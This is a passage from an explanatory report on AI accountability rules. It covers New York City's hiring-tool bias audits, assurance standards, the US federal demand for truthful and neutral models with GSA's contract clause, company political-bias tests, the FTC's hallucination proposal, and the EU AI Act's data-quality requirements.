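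The proofs also take the recorded outcomes as given. If police arrest people from one group more often for the same behaviour, arrest records will exaggerate how much the groups differ in actual crime. Software could then satisfy a fairness measure based on arrests and still treat people unfairly.

Another reply is to choose the measure that fits the use. A false match at a stadium can get an innocent visitor thrown out or detained, so the false alarm rate for each group matters most to visitors. A guard deciding whether to act on an alarm also needs to know how often alarms are right. In a home, the false match rate determines how easily a stranger can get in, and the false non-match rate determines how often the owner is locked out. IntelliVision could have published both rates for each group.

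Choosing a measure this way is sensible, but it involves a judgement about whose errors matter most, which mathematics cannot settle. It can also lead a company to make a system worse. If the clinic's false alarm rates were 10% for Group A and 2.5% for Group B, it could equalise them by giving more false alarms to healthy people in Group B, which would help nobody in Group A. Lawmakers sometimes choose the measure themselves. New York City, for example, required audits that compare how often hiring software selects people from different groups.

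## New York City's bias audits and what an auditor can certify

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has compared, within the past year, how it treats applicants of different sexes, races and ethnicities. Employers must also publish the results, but the law does not require them to promise that the software is unbiased. The city council passed the law in November 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced it since July 2023.

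### Which tools and which auditors

The law covers software that uses machine learning or statistics to score, rank, classify or recommend people who have applied for a job or might get a promotion. A program that ranks résumés for a New York office is a typical example. The law does not cover searches for people who have not yet applied, or software that only transcribes interviews.

The rules published with the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) narrow this further. The law applies only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the software's score 40% of the weight and two other factors 30% each needs an audit, but one that uses the same software and gives its score and a manager's opinion 50% each does not. Each employer decides for itself whether it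 needs an audit, and applicants cannot see the weights.

The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. Auditors need no licence. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection explains in its FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), that the city keeps no list of approved auditors.

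The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website, including the date, the source of the data, the number of applicants and the results for each group. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

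### The impact ratio

The main result is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median of all applicants instead of the selection rate.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. It allows an employer to keep using a tool whose audit shows a ratio of 0.3, although laws against discrimination still apply. Illinois's human rights law, by contrast, has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

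Readers of an audit usually compare its ratios with 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule from US federal hiring guidelines. Under this rule, agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, so the ratio of 0.75 would be a warning sign. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb". A ratio on either side of 0.8 does not settle whether there was unlawful discrimination.

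The city's rules include an invented example with 2,571 applicants. These are three of its groups:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

The last ratio is the only one in the example below 0.8, and it is very uncertain, because selecting one more Native American woman would have raised it to 0.90. The rules allow auditors to leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. These 17 women make up 0.7%, so an auditor could publish this audit without its only sign of possible bias. The exception has a good statistical reason, but it means the smallest groups may learn nothing from the audit, however many years the employer uses the tool.

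### What the ratio leaves out

The audit does not have to examine whether the people a tool selects are better at the job (the tool's validity). Software that picked applicants at random would have impact ratios close to 1 in a large sample but would be useless to the employer. The law also doesn't require results for age, disability or pregnancy. A video tool that gave low scores to people with a speech impairment could still have impact ratios of 1 for sex and race.

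For tools that give scores, an impact ratio based on the median can hide a disparity at the employer's cutoff. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 18 of them are men, women are selected at one-ninth of the men's rate.

Missing information creates another gap. Applicants often decline to state their sex or race, and the rules forbid auditors to infer it. The auditor has to leave these people out of the calculation and publish how many there were. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, calculated how much this could matter. If a group has $a$ known applicants, of whom the tool selected $s$, and $x$ more people gave no information, the group's true selection rate $r$ lies within

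$$\frac{s}{a+x}\;\le\; r\;\le\;\frac{s+x}{a+x}.$$

In the city's example, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, and another 250 applicants had an unknown sex or race. If all 250 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 170 ÷ 640, or 27%, and their impact ratio would be 0.51 instead of the reported 0.84. This worst case is very unlikely, but the audit lacks the information needed to rule it out.

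The rules also let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 discussion of AI auditing. Auditors can pool data from several employers that use the same tool, even for different kinds of jobs. If there is too little real data, they can use test data, for which the city has set no requirements. Gerchick and colleagues found audits that had used a random number generator to make up the applicants' scores. Such an audit measures the random number generator, not the tool, and its ratios are bound to look good if the sample is large.

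### What employers published

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) tested whether job applicants could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. Only 11 employers had published both.

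The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law by publishing no audit. Some may not use such software, and others may have decided that it influences their decisions too little to require an audit. Of the 26 employers that replied to the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers call this situation "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many the law covers. The sample consisted mainly of employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little information about shops or warehouses.

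Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But employers with poor results have a reason to keep them private, since a low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty for breaking Local Law 144 at $547,500 a year and note that discrimination cases can cost much more. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many tools, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it. An April 2025 executive order has since reduced the federal part of the legal risk by telling agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes alone, but applicants can still sue.

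Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Most of the difference between this figure and nine in 386 arises because the first is a share of audits and the second is a share of individual ratios. A full audit contains 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for combinations. If each ratio independently had a 9 in 386 chance of being below 0.8, about 42% of audits would contain at least one such ratio.

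Many of the audits were incomplete. In 83% of them, information on sex or race was missing for some applicants, sometimes for more applicants than the audit included. Under the worst-case assumption above, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8, and 28% could be if the applicants with missing information had the same mix of sexes and races as the others. In 86% of the audits, the researchers could not find the date when the employer began using the tool, which the law requires employers to publish.

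### The Comptroller's audit and what has changed

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a report on how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The report called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read complaint records and phoned the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring software. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the department responsible. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Even a caller who got through might have had little to report. The department asks people to name the tool, and an applicant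 who never received a notice is unlikely to know which tool was used.

The Comptroller's staff also repeated the city's review of 32 companies. They found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as audit quality, the auditor's independence and the data, where the city had found one problem. The department had not used its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

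The department replied that it had no evidence of widespread violations and too few resources to do much more than respond to complaints. The lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because the 32 companies in the review came from lists of employers that had published audits. The review could not have found an employer that used a tool without publishing an audit.

The city accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt, who work for a company that sells these audits. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, staff training, checks on whether employers renew their audits every year, and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

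Sam Levine became the department's commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the mayor has increased the department's budget and staff, that it has a new division for research and data analysis, and that algorithmic decisions are among its priorities. Levine's plan for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's report on an October city council hearing, *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. The council has ordered a study of how these tools affect employees, in the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026). More staff could fix the errors in the city's reviews, but employers would still decide whether the bias audit law applies to them.

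### What a professional auditor may sign

A New York bias audit can consist of calculations alone. Suppose a vendor wants more and asks an accounting firm to certify the statement "Our AI is unbiased". Accountants often examine claims other than past financial results under an international standard called ISAE 3000. The standard lets them accept such a job only if, among other conditions, they expect to get enough evidence and there are suitable criteria for judging the claim. The report's readers must also be able to see those criteria.

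The table applies the five characteristics of suitable criteria in ISAE 3000 to the vendor's statement and to a narrower one: "From January to June 2026, version 4.2 of our software selected women at 90% or more of the rate for men, among applicants to the 12 listed employers who stated their sex."

| Suitable criteria are | "Our AI is unbiased" | The narrower statement |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant to the reader's decisions | Nobody can tell, because the vendor names no measure | Relevant to an employer worried about unequal selection by sex |
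| Complete | They would have to cover every group, every use and every reasonable meaning of "bias" | They need to cover only selection by stated sex at 12 employers |
| Reliable, so that different auditors reach similar results | Two auditors could choose different measures and disagree | Two auditors with the same records should calculate the same ratio |
| Neutral | The vendor could pick the measure that flatters it | The vendor chose the 90% limit, but readers can compare it with the four-fifths rule |
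| Understandable | Readers would understand different things | Readers can see the group, period, version and limit |

An auditor must therefore refuse to certify the vendor's statement or narrow it. Testing would not help, because the problem arises before the auditor collects any evidence. Salaudeen and colleagues similarly distinguish a criterion, which is directly measurable, from a construct, which is abstract. A selection rate is a criterion and freedom from bias is a construct, so the vendor would have to argue that the measurement supports the broader claim.

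The vendor might offer to define "unbiased" in a footnote as an impact ratio of at least 0.8 for women. The auditor could measure that ratio, but most readers would assume the headline also covered race, age and disability. Some would also expect equal error rates, which can conflict with equal selection rates. A careful auditor would ask the vendor to replace "unbiased" in the headline with the measurement.

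Even the narrower statement requires good evidence. The employers have the application records, but the vendor usually controls the software. Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's systems and training data. The auditor would have to confirm that version 4.2 produced the results, trace a sample of applicants through the records, and decide whether too many applicants had not reported their sex.

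ISAE 3000 offers two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to conclude that the statement is correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, perhaps mainly questioning staff and recalculating the ratio from the vendor's spreadsheet, and concludes only that they found nothing to suggest a material error. A buyer who sees "independently assured" on a website should find out which level the auditor provided.

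Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, because auditors test samples, rely on records that may be wrong or forged, and have to make judgements. The standard attaches no percentage to "reasonable", so reasonable assurance is less precise than an upper confidence bound. But it covers risks that a confidence calculation leaves out, such as a vendor withholding data.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

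Vendors can also advertise a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI published in 2023. The standard applies to an organisation's management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines it uses to run its AI work. A company that sells hiring software would have to assess the software's risks and possible effects on applicants, put someone in charge of dealing with them, monitor the results, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside certification body checks that the company does these things, usually with a full audit every three years and smaller ones in between.

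The standard sets no minimum impact ratio and no maximum error rate. A company whose tool has a ratio of 0.6 could be certified if it had assessed and handled the problem as the standard requires, while a company with a ratio of 0.98 could fail because it kept no records. The certificate also applies only to a stated scope, which may be a single office or product. It is evidence that a company keeps a set of process commitments, which is useful to a customer who wants to know whether anyone will investigate a complaint. An advertisement that presents the certificate as proof of unbiased output misrepresents it.

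Professional rules for examining AI are still at an early stage. In 2025 the same standards bodies published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the organisations that issue these certificates, including the competence of their auditors. In September 2025 the British government published a roadmap for independent AI assurance, in which it planned to convene experts to draft a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and guidance on the information that assurance providers need. The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, issued guidance on AI in June 2025, but it concerns auditors' own use of AI. An accountant who examines a hiring tool therefore has a general standard for how to reach a conclusion, but no agreed criteria for fair hiring software.

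### False comfort, or a number to argue with

Critics of Local Law 144 object that such a narrow audit can do harm because people take it as proof that a tool is unbiased, and there is good evidence that this happens. Gerchick and colleagues note that when the law took effect, news outlets reported that it required companies to prove their software "isn't sexist or racist". One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit apparently did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even where most applicants' sex or race was missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

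People can at least dispute a published number in ways they can't dispute a bare statement that a tool is unbiased. Because employers had published the counts, Gerchick and colleagues could recalculate the ratios under different assumptions about missing applicants. They also noticed that several employers' audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, including JetBlue's and Pfizer's, seemed to contain results from the same analysis. The rules on pooled data may allow this, but an applicant to JetBlue might want to know whether the figures describe JetBlue. The Comptroller's staff likewise found potential violations by reading what companies had posted.

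In practice, few people can dispute the numbers. Gerchick's team of six spent hundreds of hours finding and processing the audits, partly because some employers had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. A rejected applicant is much more likely to see the word "passed" than to do this work. The researchers recommend that future laws require employers to submit audits to a public archive in a standard, machine-readable format and to keep old audits available. This would make the published numbers easier to check, but the archive would still lack audits that employers choose not to publish.

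## The US government's demand for truthful and neutral models

In July 2025 the US federal government demanded that the language models it buys be truthful and politically neutral. Unlike New York City, which requires employers to measure bias but sets no pass mark, it specified the result and left officials to work out how a supplier could promise it or a buyer could check it. When the General Services Administration (GSA) applied the demand across its contracts in autumn 2026, contractors had to promise only "reasonable efforts".

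### The executive order and the budget office's memo

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. One of its examples of such AI was a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures of them. The order set out two "Unbiased AI Principles" for the models that agencies buy.

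Under the truth-seeking principle, models "shall be truthful" when a user asks for facts or analysis, and shall acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The neutrality principle requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Both commitments are absolute, though people may disagree about which answers are slanted.

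The neutrality principle also includes a narrower rule that developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can easily find out about them. A developer can follow this rule because it knows what it instructed the model to do and can publish the instructions. Much of the later argument was about whether suppliers should be held responsible for their own conduct, as in this rule, or for whatever the model writes.

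The order required the White House budget office to take technical limits into account in its guidance for agencies. The office issued that guidance, memo M-26-04, on 11 December 2025. The memo repeats the principles word for word, but it mostly requires documents. Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a model card or similar summary of the model's training, risks and test scores, user guides, and a way to report answers that violate the principles.

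An agency that wants more assurance can ask what the developer did to make answers factual, which instructions the model receives before a user's question, and what its filters block. It can also ask for the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests. The memo gives an example, "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics", but doesn't set a passing score. The budget office advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

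These documents record what the developer did and measured. They cannot show that a model is truthful, but a vendor can truthfully promise to hand them over. The budget office also recognised that resellers may have little information to give, and that the principles matter more for some products than others. For example, it expects truth-seeking to matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

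Under the memo, agencies should make its documentation requirements "material to eligibility and payment", so that they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a problem. Under a separate law, the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly makes a false statement material to a payment can owe three times the government's loss. A vendor that has supplied its test results can safely say so, but stating that its model is truthful would be much riskier, because every vendor knows that its model sometimes gets things wrong.

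### From "commercial efforts" to "ensure"

GSA had to turn the principles into a clause that its contracting officers could use. It published two drafts of clause 552.239-7001 before settling on a final text.

| Version | What the contractor must do | How the government can test the model | Cost to the contractor if the government ends the contract for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 draft | "make commercial efforts to ensure" that the system is truthful and neutral | With its own benchmarks, which it need not disclose | Reasonable shutdown costs |
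| June 2026 draft | "ensure" that the model is truthful and neutral | With its own benchmarks, which it must disclose only if it uses them to justify action against the contractor | Reasonable shutdown costs, up to a percentage the contracting officer fills in |
| Final clause, in force since 19 October 2026 | "use reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model for accuracy and objectivity | With automated assessments of bias, truthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else the government chooses | Shutdown costs, up to 25% of the value of the affected order |

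The June draft made many concessions to industry, such as on the use of foreign components. In *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, the lawyers Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) write that only the bias provisions became stricter. They warn that because the draft removed the words "commercial efforts", a contractor could no longer excuse a breach by pointing to the model developer's normal commercial practice.

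The June draft also improved the rule about intentional bias by listing places where a contractor might introduce partisan judgements, including the choice of training data, the documents a RAG system fetches, and the instructions given to the model. An examiner could read those instructions and documents, which is much easier than deciding whether a model is neutral.

### What contractors said they could not promise

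GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft, and some of the strongest objections were to the word "must". *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), from the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of government suppliers, called truthfulness an "absolute performance standard" that no available model can guarantee in all circumstances. *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration’s Request for Comment* (2026), from a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, made the same point about accuracy and added that "neutral" and "nonpartisan" are too unclear to turn into technical measures.

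These groups represent companies that would benefit from a weaker clause, but the evidence supports them on this point. A contractor that signed the June wording would have broken its promise the first time the model gave a wrong answer, and the mathematical results described earlier give no reason to expect a model that never gives one.

Many contractors had a further problem because they sell models that other companies developed. As the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement pointed out, a model's neutrality and accuracy depend largely on its training data and weights. A company that builds a search tool around someone else's model could configure everything correctly and still have to pay shutdown costs because of how that model behaves. The coalition wanted GSA to hold a contractor liable only for breaches caused by something the contractor did or failed to do.

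Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, asked GSA to withdraw the rule. The company called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for every aspect of how a third party's AI works (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Nvidia, by contrast, worried that the duties would fall on publishers of freely downloadable models who never see government data and have no contract with the government.

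BSA also argued that the draft contradicted itself by requiring contractors to reduce bias while suggesting that they were not allowed to filter a model's answers. This seems overstated, since the draft prohibited manipulation in favour of an ideology, not filtering in general. But an official could still consider a contractor's attempt to remove bias ideological, and the draft gave them no way to resolve the disagreement.

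BSA also objected to the secret benchmarks, arguing that contractors cannot build a product to a specification they have not seen. It asked for public benchmarks and advance notice of tests. There is a good reason for secrecy, though, because developers who have the questions can train a model to answer them well without making it more truthful in general. GSA could have met both concerns by publishing the definitions, the scoring rules and some sample questions while keeping the real questions private. Contractors would then know what the government was measuring and could dispute a score, but they could not train their models on the test questions.

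### What the final clause requires

GSA released the final text as RGO-2026-01 at the end of September 2026. Under its main duty, which *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes in full, the contractor must "use reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" the model to respond to requests for factual information or analysis and to prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". The final text drops the requirement that the model "must be truthful", the requirement that it be a neutral, nonpartisan tool, and the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgements.

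The final clause goes further than restoring the March wording, in which the contractor's efforts were still meant to *ensure* an outcome. It applies the efforts to designing, training and configuring the model. This makes it close to a process commitment, but a vague one, because it does not specify which activities are enough. It also suits resellers poorly, since they can configure a model but usually cannot design or train it.

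The edited text may still contain part of the absolute commitment. The same sentence ends with a requirement, "and must acknowledge uncertainty", that applies where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The grammar leaves it unclear whether the contractor or the model must do this, and whether reasonable efforts are enough. On a strict reading, one overconfident answer would be a breach.

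The clause lets the government run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors of its choosing. According to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), the government can test the system as its own employees use it, and the contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools. This is a strength because a contractor may add instructions, filters and a document search to a model, so a test of the bare model could give a different result from a test of the product.

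A test score alone cannot show whether the contractor kept its promise. Suppose a model answers 8% of a benchmark's factual questions wrongly. To decide whether the contractor's efforts were reasonable, an official would also need to know how other models score on the same questions and what the contractor did to reduce errors. A contractor could score poorly despite careful work, or score well without it by reselling an excellent model.

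The government can stop using a model without winning that argument, because the clause allows it to suspend use "at any time". Under the June draft, the suspension could last only until the contractor had dealt with the performance problem. If the government ends a $2 million order for cause, however, the contractor could owe up to $500,000 in shutdown costs, and the two sides would then have a reason to dispute what "reasonable" means.

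According to Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, contractors must also supply, on request, documents and testing methods related to the "unbiased AI principles", even though GSA cut the list of principles from the clause. The principles remain in the executive order, under which models still "shall be truthful". GSA has softened the promise that contractors make, but it cannot change the order, which still governs what agencies may buy.

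Other parts of the clause are easier to check. If a contractor identifies a change that materially increases bias or makes answers less truthful, it must notify the government within seven days. Before replacing a model, it must make reasonable efforts to give the government access to both the old and new models for at least 30 days for a major version, or 15 days for a minor one. These duties address the problem that the system in use may differ from the one that was tested. However, the seven days begin only when the contractor identifies the change, so a contractor that tests rarely will have little to report. If another company controls the model's retirement, the contractor only has to pass on that company's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide access to the successor.

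GSA also corrected its demand for explanations. In the final clause, it asks for a summary of the steps that the system records, such as the sources it fetched, and describes this summary as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning" (quoted in Zava). A supplier can provide that summary, and a buyer who reads the clause will know that it does not explain why the model gave its answer.

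The clause covers purchases of chatbots, AI agents and other products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, but not a contractor's purely internal use. It is a "class deviation", a change GSA can make to its own rules before completing a formal rulemaking. The formal rulemaking will follow, with another chance for public comment, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. M-26-04 expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. GSA's changes do not amend other agencies' clauses, such as the Department of Energy's absolute commitment on neutrality.

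### How developers measure political bias

A government test for "unsolicited ideological content" needs a method for quantifying political bias. OpenAI and Anthropic each published such a method within four months of the executive order.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) uses paired prompts. One prompt might ask for an argument that the Republican position on health care is better, and the other for the same argument about the Democratic position. Anthropic wrote 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics, covering tasks such as essays, analysis and humour. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether both answers showed the same depth, quality and willingness to help. The test does not require either answer to be neutral, so a model can do well by writing two one-sided essays if they are equally good.

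On this measure of even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. If each score is a share of 1,350 pairs, the 95% margin of error for a model that scores 94% is about 1.3 percentage points, so chance could explain the gap between the two Claude models but not Llama 4's much lower score.

Anthropic also measured how often answers acknowledged the other side's arguments. Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 28%, although the two scored almost the same on even-handedness. An agency would prefer Opus 4.1 if it required "balance" in this sense, but would have no reason to prefer either model if it required equal treatment.

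OpenAI, in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025), scored each answer separately. It wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, and phrased the questions on each topic in different ways, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. An AI grader then looked for five faults:

- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering only one side when the user did not ask for that
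- dismissing the user's point of view
- amplifying the user's political language
- refusing to answer without a good reason

The grader scored each answer from 0 to 1, with lower scores meaning less bias. OpenAI found that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than its older ones. The models stayed close to objective when the question was neutral and were most biased when it was emotionally charged. Strongly liberal questions led to more bias than strongly conservative ones.

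OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use show any sign of political bias. As with Pieces' hallucination rate, the denominator matters, because most people use ChatGPT for things like recipes and computer code. If one answer in 100 concerns politics, a rate of 1 in 10,000 among all answers would be 1 in 100 among the political ones. The lower rate helps estimate how much biased text ChatGPT produces overall, but an agency that wants a chatbot to answer questions about public policy needs the higher one.

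### Why the tests can disagree

In Anthropic's test, GPT-5 was less even-handed than four of its five rivals, while OpenAI presented the same family of models as its least biased yet. These results are compatible, because OpenAI compared GPT-5 only with its own earlier models. But the two methods could rank the same models differently. A model that refused every political question would treat both parties alike, yet OpenAI would count each unjustified refusal as bias. OpenAI would also mark down a model that answered "yes" when asked whether to raise the minimum wage, because it gave an opinion, but that model could still write excellent essays for both sides in Anthropic's test.

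The grader is another source of disagreement. Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade the answers and found that it agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92% of the time. Pairs of human graders had agreed only 85% of the time in a similar exercise. High agreement between AI graders makes a score repeatable, but models that learned from similar text could make the same mistakes. Both companies also used their own models to grade their own products, so a buyer has good reason to want someone else's results too.

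Members of the public have judged models less favorably than the companies' own tests did. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, an independent study from May 2025, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had more than 10,000 Americans judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought that nearly all the models leaned left. The models were older than most of those in the companies' tests, and participants judged which way an answer leaned, whereas Anthropic checked whether a model would help either side equally well. A model could therefore pass Anthropic's test and still seem left-leaning to most readers when they ask it an open question.

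A perceived slant also does not prove that an answer is wrong. Suppose official figures show that crime fell last year, and one party insists that it rose. A model that reports the figures will seem biased to some of that party's voters. If it wrote equally convincing articles for both positions, it would do well on a paired test, but one of the articles would mislead its readers. The executive order demands both truth and neutrality without explaining which takes priority when they conflict. Test designers have to decide this for each topic, by treating it either as a question of fact or as a matter on which reasonable people differ.

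A company could commit to a score on any one of these tests if the contract specified the questions, the grader and the model version. If the contract required only that the model pass an unnamed test of "ideological content", the company could not make that commitment, because the same model could pass under one method and fail under another.

### Who decides what counts as ideological

Supporters of the government's approach have a reasonable case. Any buyer may specify what it wants, and a public agency has special reason to avoid a chatbot that favours one party. The altered historical pictures show that developers' choices can make a model less accurate. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that criticised the drafts, told Will that it is hard to object to testing models for bias.

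McSherry also objects to testing for "unsolicited ideological content", because people disagree about what is ideological. An official could use the phrase to reject a model for describing a subject in a way the administration dislikes. EFF (2026) and its allies had described the March draft as part of a broader effort to use federal purchasing to influence how AI companies develop their models. In a later campaign, the privacy group EPIC and its partners warned that undefined neutrality standards could make models less accurate and less safe. A developer that fears losing contracts might train its model to avoid accurate statements that sound political.

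The clause has been in force only since October, and there is little public evidence yet of how officials will use it. The risk does not depend on who is in power, since a later administration could apply the same words to different content. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another critic of the drafts, told Will that the final version leaves less room for political misuse but could still let an official pressure a vendor. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the removal of most references to the unbiased AI principles. In Tillipman's view, the changes reflect how unworkable the requirement was, "both technically and contractually".

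If GSA published its scoring rules and each model's scores, outsiders could see whether officials had treated similar models alike. Otherwise, the only party able to object may be a vendor that lost a contract for ideological content, and it may prefer to stay quiet and bid for the next contract.

### The FTC's proposal on steering and hallucination

Procurement clauses do not protect people who use AI products outside government. For them, the FTC proposed a policy statement in July 2026 on when a model's answers may deceive consumers. An executive order of December 2025 had told the FTC to explain how the law against deception applies to AI and when it overrides state laws that require changes to truthful outputs. The White House cited as an example a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which it feared could force models to produce false results.

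Under the FTC's proposal, a company may be deceiving consumers if it steers a model away from accurate answers without disclosing this. Hallucinations that result from technical limits are not deceptive in themselves. For example, a shop might be deceiving consumers if it secretly instructed its AI assistant to deny a product's recall, but not merely because the assistant invented the product's weight.

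This rule is more workable than "shall be truthful", because a company can control what it instructs a model to do and what it tells customers. It also doesn't excuse false advertising, so a company that sells a "hallucination-free" assistant would still have to substantiate that claim.

Companies influence how often their models hallucinate, as the gap between OpenAI's o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini showed. If a company knows that customers dislike "I don't know" and trains its model to guess, the false answers result partly from a technical limit and partly from a business decision. The FTC would have to decide which matters more.

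Steering is just as hard to define. Developers routinely train models to withhold some accurate information, such as instructions for making weapons, and few customers would feel deceived by that. Political topics are harder because the FTC would first have to decide which answer is accurate. It would also need the company's instructions and training records to determine whether a false answer was intentional, since customers can't tell from the answer itself. The FTC can demand such records in an investigation. However, a policy statement only explains how the agency interprets existing law, and a company could challenge that interpretation in court.

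## European rules on error-free data and accurate personal information

In April 2021, four years before the US government made its own demand for perfection from AI suppliers, the European Commission proposed that the data used to build certain AI systems be "free of errors and complete". The final law, the AI Act of 2024, softened this requirement by adding "to the best extent possible". However, the EU's data protection law still requires personal data to be accurate, and complaints against OpenAI are testing whether a language model can comply.

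### From "free of errors" to "the best extent possible"

The requirement is in Article 10(3) of the AI Act. It covers the data used to train and test high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps doctors diagnose patients.

Nobody knew how to meet the 2021 version of the rule on error-free data, because large datasets contain mistakes even after years of use. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used software to find suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets and had people check them. They estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, and at least 6% in one part of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photos. Medical images may have no agreed correct label, because specialists can disagree about what a scan shows.

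"Complete" is just as difficult. Suppose a condition affects one patient in 100,000, and a company collects scans from 100,000 randomly chosen patients. The chance that the data contain no example of the condition is

$$(1-0.00001)^{100{,}000}\approx 37\%.$$

With a million patients the chance is close to zero, but the same problem returns for rarer conditions.

The Parliament and the member states' governments proposed different remedies. The governments' 2022 version added "to the best extent possible". The Parliament's 2023 version required data to be "appropriately vetted for errors", which is a process commitment because an examiner can check whether and how a company vetted its data. The final text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 10*, uses the governments' phrase and requires data to be complete only "in view of the intended purpose".

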